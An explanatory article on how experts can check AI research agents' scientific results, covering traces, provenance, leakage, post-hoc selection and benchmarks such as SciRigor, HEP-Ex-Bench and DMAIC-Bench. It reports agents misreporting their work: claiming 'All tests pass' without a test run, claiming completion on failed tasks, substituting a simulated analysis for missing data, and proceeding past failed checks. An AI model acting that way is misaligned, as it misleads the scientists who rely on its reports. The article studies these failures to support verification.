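# What a domain expert should inspect before trusting an AI agent's scientific result

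## What an AI agent's scientific result consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. Given a question and a dataset, it writes code, runs it, reads the output and repeats these steps until it returns a result consisting of numbers, figures and a written conclusion. Research groups and companies have built such agents for biology, astrophysics, chemistry and materials science. To judge whether a result is sound enough to build on, an expert needs to know what it contains and how much of it the agent passed on.

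### What the agent hands over

What an agent returns varies by system. Denario, a research assistant that combines several agents, has an analysis module that returns one file of written results and one folder of plots, according to *The Denario project* (2025). Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours and returns three or four reports. Each statement in them cites either a published paper or a notebook, a file that holds code together with its output. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that each run draws on an average of 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of complete scientific workflows by the Apodex Team, requires reports, tables, figures, working code and simulation output that agree with one another.

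The result also includes the trace, which is the logged sequence of the agent's steps, with its tool calls, code, outputs and discarded attempts. It is the most complete record of the work but probably the least read, and many experts see little besides the report. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, point out that traces are usually too long for a person to review, and that a model's own explanations don't reliably show how it produced an output.

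*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much agents' reports leave out. The study covered 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for software developers, and compared each agent's stated plan, action log and closing report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, but a language model that tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the report alone scored only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of actions omitted was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions whose code the developer later had to correct, so a sparse report gave little warning of problems.

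In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of software work, one agent wrote "All tests pass" in its report, although its log showed only text searches through the test files and no test run. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. The scientific equivalent would be a methods paragraph that describes the analysis the agent planned instead of the one it ran. The study covered only software work, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in scientific reports.

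### One small analysis, from table to sentence

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives an agent a table of 2,000 stays by 1,100 patients and asks whether a blood marker, measured at admission, helps predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The agent returns a two-page report with a figure. The report ends with the sentence "The marker predicts readmission (AUC 0.78), and lowering it could prevent returns to hospital." AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen stay that led to a readmission than to a randomly chosen stay that did not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

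That sentence contains more than one claim. A claim is a single checkable statement, such as a number, a direction of effect, a description of method or a citation. The support path for the number 0.78 is the complete chain from the data, through each transformation and result, to the claim. Provenance is the record that links the claim to the data, code, run or source that produced it, so that someone can trace that path back. Without provenance, an expert cannot tell whether the figure came from one run and the 0.78 from another.

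The agent first has to choose which hospital stays to include. It drops those with no marker value and keeps the rest, including 120 that ended in the patient's death. These have a zero in the readmission column, just like the stays of patients who went home and stayed well. If the marker is highest in dying patients, the model will associate very high values with a low risk of readmission. The code runs without errors, but a physician given the row counts would spot the mistake in seconds.

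The agent then splits the table at random, fits a model on some of the stays and tests it on the others. Many patients have several stays, so the same people appear in both sets, and the model can score well by learning traits specific to them. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data, or from the answer, reaches the method before its evaluation. A cruder form would be including a column that staff fill in only after a readmission. Splitting by patient fixes the first problem, and keeping only columns whose values are known at discharge, when a doctor would need the prediction, fixes the second.

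The report then compares 0.78 with 0.5, the score expected from guessing, which nearly any method beats. A baseline is a simpler or established method that a new one must beat under the same data, budget and metric. Here, the appropriate baseline is the hospital's existing points score, which is based on age, earlier admissions and length of stay. If that score reaches 0.77 on the same test patients, the marker has added almost nothing.

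The trace, which nobody at the hospital opened, holds 20 runs, with different cut-offs for the marker, different models, and the over-85s in or out. Each full set of choices (outcome, sample, controls, model, test) is one analysis path. Their AUCs range from 0.69 to 0.78, and the report gives the top one without mentioning the rest. That is post-hoc selection: trying many analyses or models and reporting the one that came out best. A small calculation gives a feel for the damage. Suppose a marker has no relation to readmission, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

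$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Runs on the same dataset overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but it stays above 5%. Testing on a portion of the data that none of the 20 runs had used would give an unbiased estimate. Several equally defensible paths may also lead to different results, which is a problem even when the agent discloses everything.

The last part of the result is its wording. "Lowering it could prevent returns" is a causal claim, but the table contains only associations, and the marker may just reflect how ill people are. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that further analysis of the same observations cannot replace an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

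Suppose a colleague reruns the agent's code and gets 0.78 again. This is a reproduction, which means getting the same result from the same data, either by rerunning the code or by rebuilding the analysis. The rerun rules out an invented number, but the problems with the dead patients, the leak and the selection remain. Rebuilding the analysis independently is more likely to expose them, because a second analyst has to decide afresh how to handle the deaths. Replication means testing the same claim on new data, such as data from another hospital.

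The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) also distinguishes the two terms by whether the data are old or new, but it defines "reproducibility" more narrowly, requiring the same code. It also warns that some disciplines swap the two terms, so "successfully replicated" in an agent's report may describe only a rerun of the original analysis.

An expert can also test the agent's procedure without new patients by shuffling the readmission column among the existing ones, which removes any real link with the marker. The right answer is then "no effect", so if the agent regularly reports a predictive marker on shuffled data, its procedure produces false findings.

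In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific workflows, an agent found that the raw mass-spectrometry files for its task were missing, so it built a simulated quantitative analysis from protein sequences and annotation tables. In another task, the agent's convergence checks confirmed that the runs had finished, but not that the computation responded to the numerical settings under test.

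### Good averages, unsound analyses

Developers usually describe an agent's quality by its aggregate accuracy, which is the share of answers or statements judged correct across many tasks or claims. The hospital needs to know about workflow soundness, which is whether each step of this particular analysis was valid, whatever its final answer. An invalid analysis can still reach a correct answer. If the marker really does predict readmission, a grader with an answer key will mark the agent correct without noticing the leak or the dead patients.

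An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across reports. An agent whose claims are right 90% of the time might get every claim right in nine reports and every claim wrong in a tenth, or it might get a tenth of the claims wrong in every report. If each report makes 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, only about 12% of reports will be free of errors.

*FrontierChallenge* measures the gap. Each of its 97 tasks had its own grader, which scored the agent's files from 0 to 100, and a task counted as complete only if the submission met every requirement. Across combinations of model and software, average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, while completion rates ranged from 3.1% to 20.6%. On the six electrochemistry tasks, the best average was 94.9, but no combination completed any of them. Among the Claude Code runs that fell short, 75.5% still ended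 with a message claiming completion. A submission can fail because of a missing file, so an incomplete one may still be scientifically sound. OpenAI has also since released a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which shared the top completion rate. Even with newer models, though, a high average score can occur when most submissions have something wrong with them.

An agent's errors may not be visible. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics, and scored separately whether its code produced a file of the right shape and whether the numbers in the file were right. With access to the cosmology software's documentation, the system averaged 0.85 out of 1 on 14 short calculations. Its main failure on these was code that ran without errors but computed the wrong thing.

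Their longer tasks included traps that a specialist would recognize. One asked for the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, from supernova data alone. Those data cannot determine it without an independent measure of distance, because changing the assumed brightness of the supernovae has the same effect as changing the expansion rate. A reliable analyst would point this out. Across the longer tasks, the system frequently returned physically inconsistent estimates without flagging them. Newer benchmarks that score the whole support path come closer to detecting such faults, but their results are still averages over tasks.

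### What a proof checker can and cannot settle

Mathematicians can partly avoid relying on an agent's reasoning by using Lean, a proof assistant. The author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) notes that people then need to trust only the checker, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof.

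Someone must still read the formal statement and compare it with the intended one. In one formalisation from kinetic theory, Lean accepted a statement that was true only because the class of objects it referred to contained nothing but the zero function. A human reviewer caught the error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five sets of Lean problems, found 398 mechanically certified defects, including vacuously true theorems. Even so, the checker removes most of the reviewer's work, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

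The hospital has no kernel to check its agent's result, and the agent's code could pass every software test while still counting patients who died as healthy. Fa and Culjak attribute the difference to the effects of repeated revision. When an agent revises a program, each failed test eliminates a wrong version, so fewer candidates remain. But when it revises an analysis of a fixed dataset, each new choice of sample or model tends to add another plausible explanation, and only new measurements can eliminate any of them.

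To show how easily this happens, they gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals, and restricted both to choices an epidemiologist could defend. The agent told to link vitamin D to fewer depressive symptoms found that questionnaire scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with a 95% interval from 0.068 to 0.023 points lower. The agent told to find no link got an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855). The two estimates are compatible even though the agents' conclusions conflict. The second agent's result is per 1 nmol/L, and when converted to the first agent's units, its interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which contains the first agent's estimate. A reader with only one of the reports could not tell that the agent was given its goal before it did the analysis.

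### An old problem with a new kind of author

Human researchers have always dropped the wrong rows and reported the best of several runs, but agents differ partly in how little effort each result takes. According to *Symposium* (2026), which proposes shared records for communities of research agents, one researcher's agent can plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of agents on subscriptions costing $800 a month. Within weeks they had material for 45 papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, some with a simulated referee report and a revision responding to it. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months. Polish used to be weak evidence that somebody had taken trouble over a result, but agents can now produce it with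 almost no effort. As Fa and Culjak observe, an agent that can easily produce an analysis can also easily try to break it, which leaves less excuse for not trying.

The other change is that the author is no longer human. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the gap between what science produces and what people can verify. Earlier remedies, such as peer review and statements of who contributed what, all assumed a human author whom others could question and sanction. Humans cannot fully explain their reasoning either, but Mo argues that colleagues believe them because unreliable explanations damage a reputation, misconduct can end a career, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions about weak spots. An agent will also answer questions, but its answer may not reflect how it reached the result,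 and the agent faces no penalty if the answer is false.

Mo instead proposes a workflow that records its prompts, model versions, code, outputs and the links from data to conclusion as the work proceeds. The origin of an idea can stay obscure, as it often does with people, provided that others can inspect its justification. Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who examined two automated research systems and found leakage, misused metrics, post-hoc selection and badly chosen benchmarks. These faults were easy to overlook in the finished paper, and finding them required the logs and the code.

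Mo accepts that the person who ran the agent still has a career and a reputation, and wants that person to be accountable, but someone who has read only the report can answer few questions about it. Mo's forecast that the gap could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years is much weaker, because it extrapolates from the length of task that agents can complete, not the volume of results needing review, and assumes that human checking capacity stays constant.

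Some of the checking can be done by an auditor agent, an AI agent that checks another agent's work. Mo objects that the auditor's verdicts would also need verifying, and so on until the chain ends in human judgement. Mo is right, but people do not have to repeat every check. They can recheck a random sample of the verdicts to estimate how often the auditor is wrong, as Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest for comparisons between formal statements and intended claims. The sample reveals only the errors that the people rechecking it can recognise.

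## Benchmarks that score the whole path from data to claim

Someone who rechecks an agent's analysis can report only the errors they recognise. A benchmark depends less on what a checker recognises if its builders work out in advance what each step should produce. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 analyses from 27 published articles. Its evaluator, which is mostly a program, starts from the data and follows the agent's steps forward to each claim, whereas experts who grade a report statement by statement and auditors of finished papers work backwards from the text.

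### Rebuilding an analysis from its run

Each case covers one figure, or a few related panels, from a published study. The builders accepted a figure only if the authors' plotting code and every file it read were public, and if two clean runs of the code reproduced the figure. They then turned the analysis into a standard task, ran the task twice, and had people audit it. These conditions favour fields that share code and data. Economics and policy, computing and information science, and social and behavioural science supply 69 of the 100 cases, while the life and physical sciences supply 16.

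The agent receives a scientific question, data that are ready to analyse, and notes on the study and its measurements. It does not see the paper, the authors' code, the original figure or the scoring rules. It must submit five files: an analysis script, numerical results, a figure, a list of claims, and a provenance record. The script must regenerate the results, figure and claims when the evaluator runs it.

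During that run, the evaluator logs which files the script opens, which rows and columns it selects and which operations it applies. It recomputes the results independently and captures the numbers plotted in the figure, so it does not have to judge the image. Each claim has structured fields for its direction, size, population and strength of inference, which the evaluator compares with the verified results and figure. A link between two items in the agent's provenance record counts only if the run confirms it. An automatic matcher handles differences in wording but cannot overrule a failed numerical check.

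The evaluator scores items and links separately. An item is faithful if it matches the reference analysis. A link is valid if one item in the submission supports the next. A claim can therefore accurately report the agent's own result even when that result is wrong.

One case asks how extreme heat changes the workload of food-delivery workers. The input tables give each estimate and both ends of its 95% confidence interval on a logarithmic scale, so the agent has to convert all three values to percentages with $100(e^{x}-1)$. The correct answer is that each worker completes 18.0% more orders at lunchtime on days above 40 °C than at 20 °C, with an interval from 12.6% to 23.6%. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that converts the estimate but not the interval. It could still write the correct sentence, including the interval, but its results file would list limits of about 0.12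 and 0.21 beside an estimate of 18.0, and the uncertainty band in its figure would be on the same wrong scale. A grader who compared the sentence with the paper would mark it correct, but an expert who opened the results file would notice that the interval does not contain the estimate.

### The weakest-link rule

Liu and colleagues score a claim in two steps, first its support and then the claim as a whole:

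$$A_k=\max_{p}\;\min_{z\in p}\,s(z),\qquad \text{score}=\min(A_{\text{numbers}},\,A_{\text{figure}},\,F).$$

Here $s(z)$ is the score, from 0 to 1, of one item or link $z$ on a path $p$, and the path's score is the lowest $s(z)$ on it. $A_k$ is the claim's support from paths of kind $k$, either computational (through the numbers) or visual (through the figure), and equals the score of the best accepted path of that kind. $F$ is the fidelity of the claim itself. The claim's final score is the lowest of its computational support, its visual support and $F$.

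Suppose the evaluator gave these scores to the hospital agent's claim that the blood marker predicts readmission:

| Part of the support path | Score |
|---|---|
| Data loaded | 1.0 |
| Choice of stays (counts patients who died as healthy) | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.9 |
| Link from AUC to claim | 1.0 |
| Figure | 0.9 |
| Link from figure to claim | 1.0 |
| Claim itself | 1.0 |

The average is 0.86, but the claim scores 0.2. Its computational and visual paths both run through the choice of stays, so each scores 0.2. If the agent also ran a second accepted analysis that handled the deaths properly and whose worst part scored 0.7, computational support would rise to 0.7, because the best path sets that score. The claim would stay at 0.2 until the agent redrew the figure from the second analysis.

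The minimum is also flawed, because it doesn't reflect how many parts scored low. A path with one part at 0.7 gets the same score as a path with five parts at 0.7, although the second gives more reason for doubt.

A run counts as a strict success only if the script works, every required claim has complete support, no main claim lacks support, and the figure meets all its fixed requirements. A separate soft score gives partial credit.

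### Consistent reports of wrong results

Liu and colleagues tested 11 configurations of models and settings. The table shows five of them, with all values in percent.

| Configuration | Script ran | Results match reference | Claims agree with own results | Soft score | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.4 | 62.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 100.0 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 61.1 | 13.0 |
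| GPT-5.6, low effort | 88.0 | 47.2 | 97.9 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0 | 36.4 | 73.2 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0 | 40.6 | 71.9 | 22.1 | 0.0 |

The best configuration had a soft score of 62.6% but achieved strict success in only 18.0% of cases. With 100 cases, the gap between 18 and 13 successes could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 at low effort had the highest agreement between claims and results of all 11 configurations but had no strict successes.

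Among runs whose script worked, claims agreed with the agent's own results 91.8% of the time when those results were faithful and 91.0% of the time when they were not. An agent that selects the wrong rows can still copy the resulting number correctly into a sentence, so agreement between the text and the numbers shows little more than careful copying.

In the same data, checking whether a run's claims agree with its results reveals little about whether those results are faithful. Of the 718 runs whose script worked, 50.7% had faithful results. Among those whose claims also agreed with their results, the share works out to 50.9%. Checking the figures is slightly more useful, since they agreed with faithful results 97.3% of the time and with unfaithful ones 82.2% of the time. A matching figure raises the share of faithful results only to about 55%, but a mismatch is a strong warning, since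 roughly 87% of the runs whose figure contradicted their results had unfaithful results.

Most of the 936 failed runs went wrong early. In 48.2%, the first error occurred when the agent selected or transformed the data. Another 30.1% had unusable files or a script that did not run, 11.9% first went wrong in computing the result, and 9.8% went wrong later. Excluding file and execution failures, about 69% began in data selection or transformation. These figures count only the first error in each run, so they understate later errors. Even so, an expert with an hour should probably check the row selection and transformations before the figure or the prose.

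On larger tasks, numerical support for the claims fell more than the score for the claims alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the share of cases in which verified numbers supported every claim fell from 45.7% with one input file to 25.0% with five or more. The score for the claims alone fell from 71.7% to 63.7%.

### When the outcome is good and a step is wrong

In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) scored the same runs by outcome and by process. They gave agents eight published datasets of brain recordings from mice, along with each dataset's paper, the paper's code and detailed instructions, and asked them to convert each dataset into a common format. A program they supplied then trained a decoder, a simple model that uses neural activity to predict something about the animal or its task, such as the animal's position. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with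 GPT-5.4 each attempted every dataset three times.

To check the outcome of each run, Zhang and Branson compared its number of sessions, trials and neurons, and its decoder accuracy, with those from a conversion they had written by hand. To assess the process, they divided the work into decisions, such as which neurons to keep or how to handle dropped video frames. Two people independently rated 1,236 of these decisions on a five-level scale from "incorrect" to "better" than the reference. Every run produced a file that the decoder could use, and one rater accepted about 87% of the decisions, but only 11 of the 48 runs passed every outcome check.

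Some serious errors passed the outcome checks. One dataset has a field called `R` that records the side the mouse was supposed to lick, though it looks like a record of the mouse licking to the right. Four of six runs used the field as the mouse's actual response, and all four resulting decoders passed the check on predicting lick direction. In another dataset, an agent averaged neural activity over 750-millisecond windows, which removed much of its variation over time. The raters marked this as incorrect, but the decoder beat the reference on four of five variables.

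In a third dataset, all three Claude Code runs swapped left and right. Decoder accuracy cannot reveal such a swap, because a model learns reversed labels as easily as correct ones. One of the scripts contained a comment that gave the wrong convention as fact. Since the code and the comment agree, a neuroscientist would need to check them against the dataset's documentation.

An agent's notes can be correct while its code is wrong. In one dataset, a microscope recorded several layers of the brain at once. The code in all six runs treated the layers as separate sessions, even though every agent had written in its notes that a single session could contain several such recordings.

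Outcome checks can also reject harmless choices. Zhang and Branson describe an agent that recorded one input in seconds rather than in minutes, as the reference did, which made no difference to the decoder.

A drawback of process scoring is that experts disagree about what counts as a mistake. The two raters agreed on whether to accept a decision 90% of the time, but mostly on decisions they both accepted. Of the 159 decisions that one rater rejected, the other also rejected 95 (60%).

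Zhang and Branson later repeated the test with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and revised instructions. Opus 5 averaged 91% on process, this time scored by AI judges that had the reference solutions. It passed every outcome check in 7 of 24 runs, up from 5 for the older Claude model, while Codex fell from 6 to 4. The combined total was again 11 of 48 runs.

### Other defensible analyses

In SciRigor, "faithful" means that a result matches a published analysis, which could itself be flawed. An agent that made a different but defensible choice might therefore lose marks. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues list acceptable alternative methods and figure designs before the test. Experts review any method outside the list, and if they accept it, they add it and rescore the run. But the listed alternatives come from the source study, so the published approach still has an advantage.

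This problem could make the strict success rate too low, but it hardly affects the finding on consistency. Suppose half of the results marked unfaithful were defensible, and claims agreed with those 91.8% of the time. Claims would then have agreed with the truly wrong results 90.2% of the time, which is nearly the same.

*SciWorkBench* tries to avoid the problem by not prescribing a path. Experts write a scoring guide for each of its 98 tasks, and an AI grader applies it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average, 57.38 out of 100, and Opus 5 averaged 57.31. But a scoring guide can still favor a reference analysis. In one example task, the agent has to choose its own analyses to explain why some ruthenium oxide catalysts last longer than others. The guide awards points for matching particular ratios to within 0.5%, so an agent that answered the question with other valid measures would lose those points.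 The benchmark's failure analysis supports the warning about internal checks. Agents often confirmed that code ran and files existed, but less often checked whether the result was consistent with the evidence.

### Hidden truths and an expert's score

SciRigor reports no human score, so its 18.0% does not show that agents do worse than scientists would. A researcher who had to produce the same five files without seeing the paper might also fail often. SciRigor also tested no models newer than GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

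*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps for particle physics without needing to prescribe a method. An agent has up to 7.5 hours to build an analysis on one simulated dataset. The evaluators then freeze its code and run it on 10 to 40 hidden datasets per task, each with different true values and a different detector response. An agent that recalls the published Higgs boson mass of 125 GeV instead of measuring it will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV.

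For each hidden dataset, the main part of the penalty is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}+\tfrac12\left(z^2-1\right),\qquad z=\frac{x-t}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the agent's value, $\sigma$ is its stated uncertainty, $t$ is the hidden truth and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is the uncertainty of an expert's analysis of the same data. The first term rewards precision and the second punishes false precision. Suppose an agent's error equals its stated uncertainty, so that $z=1$. If it halves the stated uncertainty without becoming more accurate, it gains 0.69 on the first term and loses 1.5 on the second.

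Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert analysis's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. A score of 50% corresponds roughly to matching the expert's precision with half the data. On one of the four tasks, the calibration of particle jets, six Gemini sessions beat the expert analysis. Agents often reported uncertainties as small as the expert's, but their results were further from the truth than those uncertainties allowed. Someone reading a single report could not detect the error, because the error bars would look as good as an expert's.

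Results also varied between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, the best session with Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89% of the expert analysis, but the model's average was 49%. Novák and colleagues can measure all this because they planted the true values themselves, which requires a realistic simulation. The expert analysis is also a prepared standard, not the work of a physicist under the same time limit.

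### Newer models that ignore a failed check

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks from industrial quality control. In these tasks, an analysis is valid only if an earlier check passes. If a gauge is too unreliable, for example, its readings cannot support a comparison between machines. Every check that fails in one version of a task passes in another, so an agent cannot score well by always stopping.

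Agents took the right route at 92% of the checks that passed and 19% of those that failed. In 272 decisions, an agent had correctly computed and reported the failing value, but still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failing value appears in the trace before the analysis it should have prevented.

Peng and colleagues count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the failed checks that agents reached (interval 31% to 61%). Scoring the trace is harsher than scoring the report, but the 47% is more relevant to someone who wants to use the conclusion.

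Instructions made a large difference for some models. When the task stated that a justified stop counted as completion, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy at passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. On a smaller set of genomics tasks, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions when the instructions explained what a failed check meant. The industrial failure rate therefore may not apply to other fields. However, in 9 of the 10 genomics errors, the model had again computed the warning correctly before making the wrong decision.

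## Expert grading of agents' reports, and one disputed discovery

Benchmarks need a reference answer, a planted truth or at least a scoring guide. None of these exists for a question that nobody has answered, so developers usually ask specialists to judge the agent's report. Specialists can notice that a result is trivial, overstated or already known, which programs can rarely do. How much to trust their verdict depends on what they saw and how they checked it.

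### How specialists graded Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether each came from the agent's own data analysis, the scientific literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists, whom they describe as independent, then marked each statement "supported" or "refuted".

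The graders did not see the agent's code or the papers it cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if their own work gave a different result. This is far more demanding than reading a report for plausibility, and it kept the graders from repeating a mistake by following the agent's code. But their verdicts don't directly test the code, which can be wrong even when the statement is right, as in the hospital example. A refutation also doesn't necessarily mean the agent was wrong, since the grader and the agent may have made different but defensible choices.

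Graders could at first answer "unsure". Mitchener and colleagues reviewed those answers, clarified any statement that was malformed or incomplete, and asked the grader for a definite verdict on it. The final score therefore covers some statements in a clarified form that readers of a Kosmos report don't see.

Overall, the graders supported 79.4% of the statements. Mitchener and colleagues give percentages for each type, and only one set of whole numbers fits them:

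| Origin of statement | Supported | Refuted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 8 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 5 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 | 8 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 21 | 79.4% |

### Why the weakest category matters most

The average is high partly because few of the statements were interpretations. If the graders had refuted all 19 interpretations, 70 of the 102 statements (69%) would still have been right. Interpretations made up 19% of the statements but 38% of the errors. The 57.9% accuracy for interpretations is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%, and that assumes the 19 statements are independent, which is doubtful because they come from only three reports.

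Readers mostly want the interpretation, though. One Kosmos run investigated why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable to ageing. Its data analysis found that the activity of the gene *Atp10a* falls with age in those neurons in mice. Its literature search identified the gene's product as a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then proposed that as flippases decline, one of these molecules appears on the outer surface, where it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. This proposed mechanism is the discovery, and it is an interpretation, the category in which graders refuted 8 of 19 statements.

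Suppose a conclusion needs one correct statement of each type, and that errors are independent. The chance that all three are correct is

$$0.855 \times 0.821 \times 0.579 \approx 0.41.$$

If errors tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed the 58% of the weakest type.

Besides grading this finding, Mitchener and colleagues looked for the same decline in mouse data from another research group. They found a smaller decline there and a comparable trend in human brain tissue, which makes the fall in flippase activity fairly secure. But all these datasets measure gene activity, so they cannot show whether the fat molecule reached the outer surface or whether immune cells ate the neurons. The proposed mechanism is still a hypothesis.

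Another run shows the same split. Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice whose bodies had cooled into a protective, torpor-like state. For the top 15 metabolites, its estimates of change matched those of the original researchers almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.998$). This is good evidence that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly, but close agreement was expected because both analyses used the same measurements. Kosmos also concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two processes apart would require measurements over time, and the data contained only the amounts present at one moment.

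They suspect that interpretation scored badly because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. Evaluators also found that it makes claims that are too strong. It also invents unusual metrics that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret, so a grader may exactly reproduce a number that doesn't mean very much.

The grading dates from November 2025, so newer agents may well do better. The graders also judged only Kosmos's statements, and without a blind comparison with human-written reports, it is hard to say whether 79.4% is worse than a busy research group would score.

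### Months of work, and hours of checking

Academic collaborators of the Kosmos team also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the findings of one full run. The average of seven estimates was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate from the amount of work done, allowing 15 minutes for each paper, two hours for each data analysis and 174 working hours in a month. For an average run this gives

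$$\frac{1500\times 0.25 + 166\times 2}{174}\approx 4.1\ \text{months}.$$

The formula counts a wrong analysis the same as a right one and counts irrelevant papers in full. The collaborators' estimate is closer to what a scientist cares about because it concerns findings, but the collaborators were working with the developers.

Neither figure subtracts the time needed for checking. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives, each with about 25 claims drawn from eight or nine agent runs. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims per narrative would be wrong, and the report wouldn't mark which ones. If all the runs behind one narrative were data analyses, rebuilding them at the paper's rate of two hours each would take about 17 hours. That time would still be well spent if the narrative contains a real discovery. Mitchener and colleagues similarly argue that Kosmos's value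 lies in uncovering true and interesting phenomena, not in always being correct.

### Selection before the grader arrives

People select the reports that graders see, and sometimes edit them first. In one Kosmos study, of protein changes in brain cells from Alzheimer's cases, the team ran the agent for 35 cycles and generated reports after cycles 8 and 35. They thought the earlier report had a more cohesive narrative, so they wrote new titles and summaries for its discoveries. Kosmos then produced a final report from these summaries and the results of all 35 cycles. The team disclosed this in the methods section, and supervisors normally do this kind of editing. But an expert who read only the final report might credit the agent with a choice of emphasis that people had made.

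The same study illustrates a weak form of confirmation. Kosmos had claimed that a score for proteins in the material around cells declined as the disease progressed, and that the decline became 3.47 times faster after a particular point. The team gave the data-analysis agent the same dataset and asked it to test that claim, including the location of the point and the 3.47 figure in the request. All five attempts strongly supported the claim. An agent given the expected answer can look for an analysis that produces it, and five runs of the same agent are likely to miss the same problems. Giving it the question without the answer would have been a harder test. The team also used a public dataset from another study, which can reveal problems that another run on the original data cannot.

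For three of the seven published discoveries, the focus and results of preliminary runs varied with how people had preprocessed the data. Separate runs on the same data may also lead to different discoveries. Before relying on a report, an expert should ask how many runs came before it and why the team chose the run it describes.

### Confirmation on other data

A stronger approach is to test an agent's hypotheses on data it has not used. *OpenScientist* (2026), a preprint by Roberts and colleagues, presents an open-source agent that investigates questions set by biomedical researchers. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, domain experts evaluated the agent on four clinical case studies. In one, it generated hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, progresses between stages, and some held up in an external cohort of 162. The agent also correctly rejected patterns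 in a randomised control dataset.

In another case study, OpenScientist took 40 minutes to complete an Alzheimer's biomarker analysis that had taken human scientists several weeks. Researchers had specified this analysis in advance, which left the agent fewer chances to make a bad choice, so the result is better evidence of its speed than of its judgement.

The myeloma result is more informative, because data from new patients can contradict a hypothesis that every grader finds convincing. The strength of the result depends on how many hypotheses the agent proposed and how many failed. The evidence for OpenScientist is also not entirely independent of the evidence for Kosmos, since Eric Landsness and Randall Bateman co-authored both papers.

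AutoDiscovery, from the research institute Ai2, chooses its own hypotheses. Ai2 (2026) reports in its September newsletter that a joint team with the health-care organisation Providence ran it on The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the most heavily studied cancer datasets. The system searched for unexpected patterns and found a cancer signal that Providence researchers later confirmed.

The confirmation deserves most of the credit, because a search for surprises will also find flukes and faults in the data. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If its test detects 80% of the true ones and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others, it will report 8 real effects and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of its findings will be real. If researchers then test all the findings on new patients with the same error rates, about 6.4 real effects and 2.5 false ones will survive, raising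 the real share to 72%. Reanalyzing the same patients' data would help much less, because most flukes would still be there. An expert would therefore want to know how many hypotheses AutoDiscovery tested and whether the confirmation used patients from outside the Atlas.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

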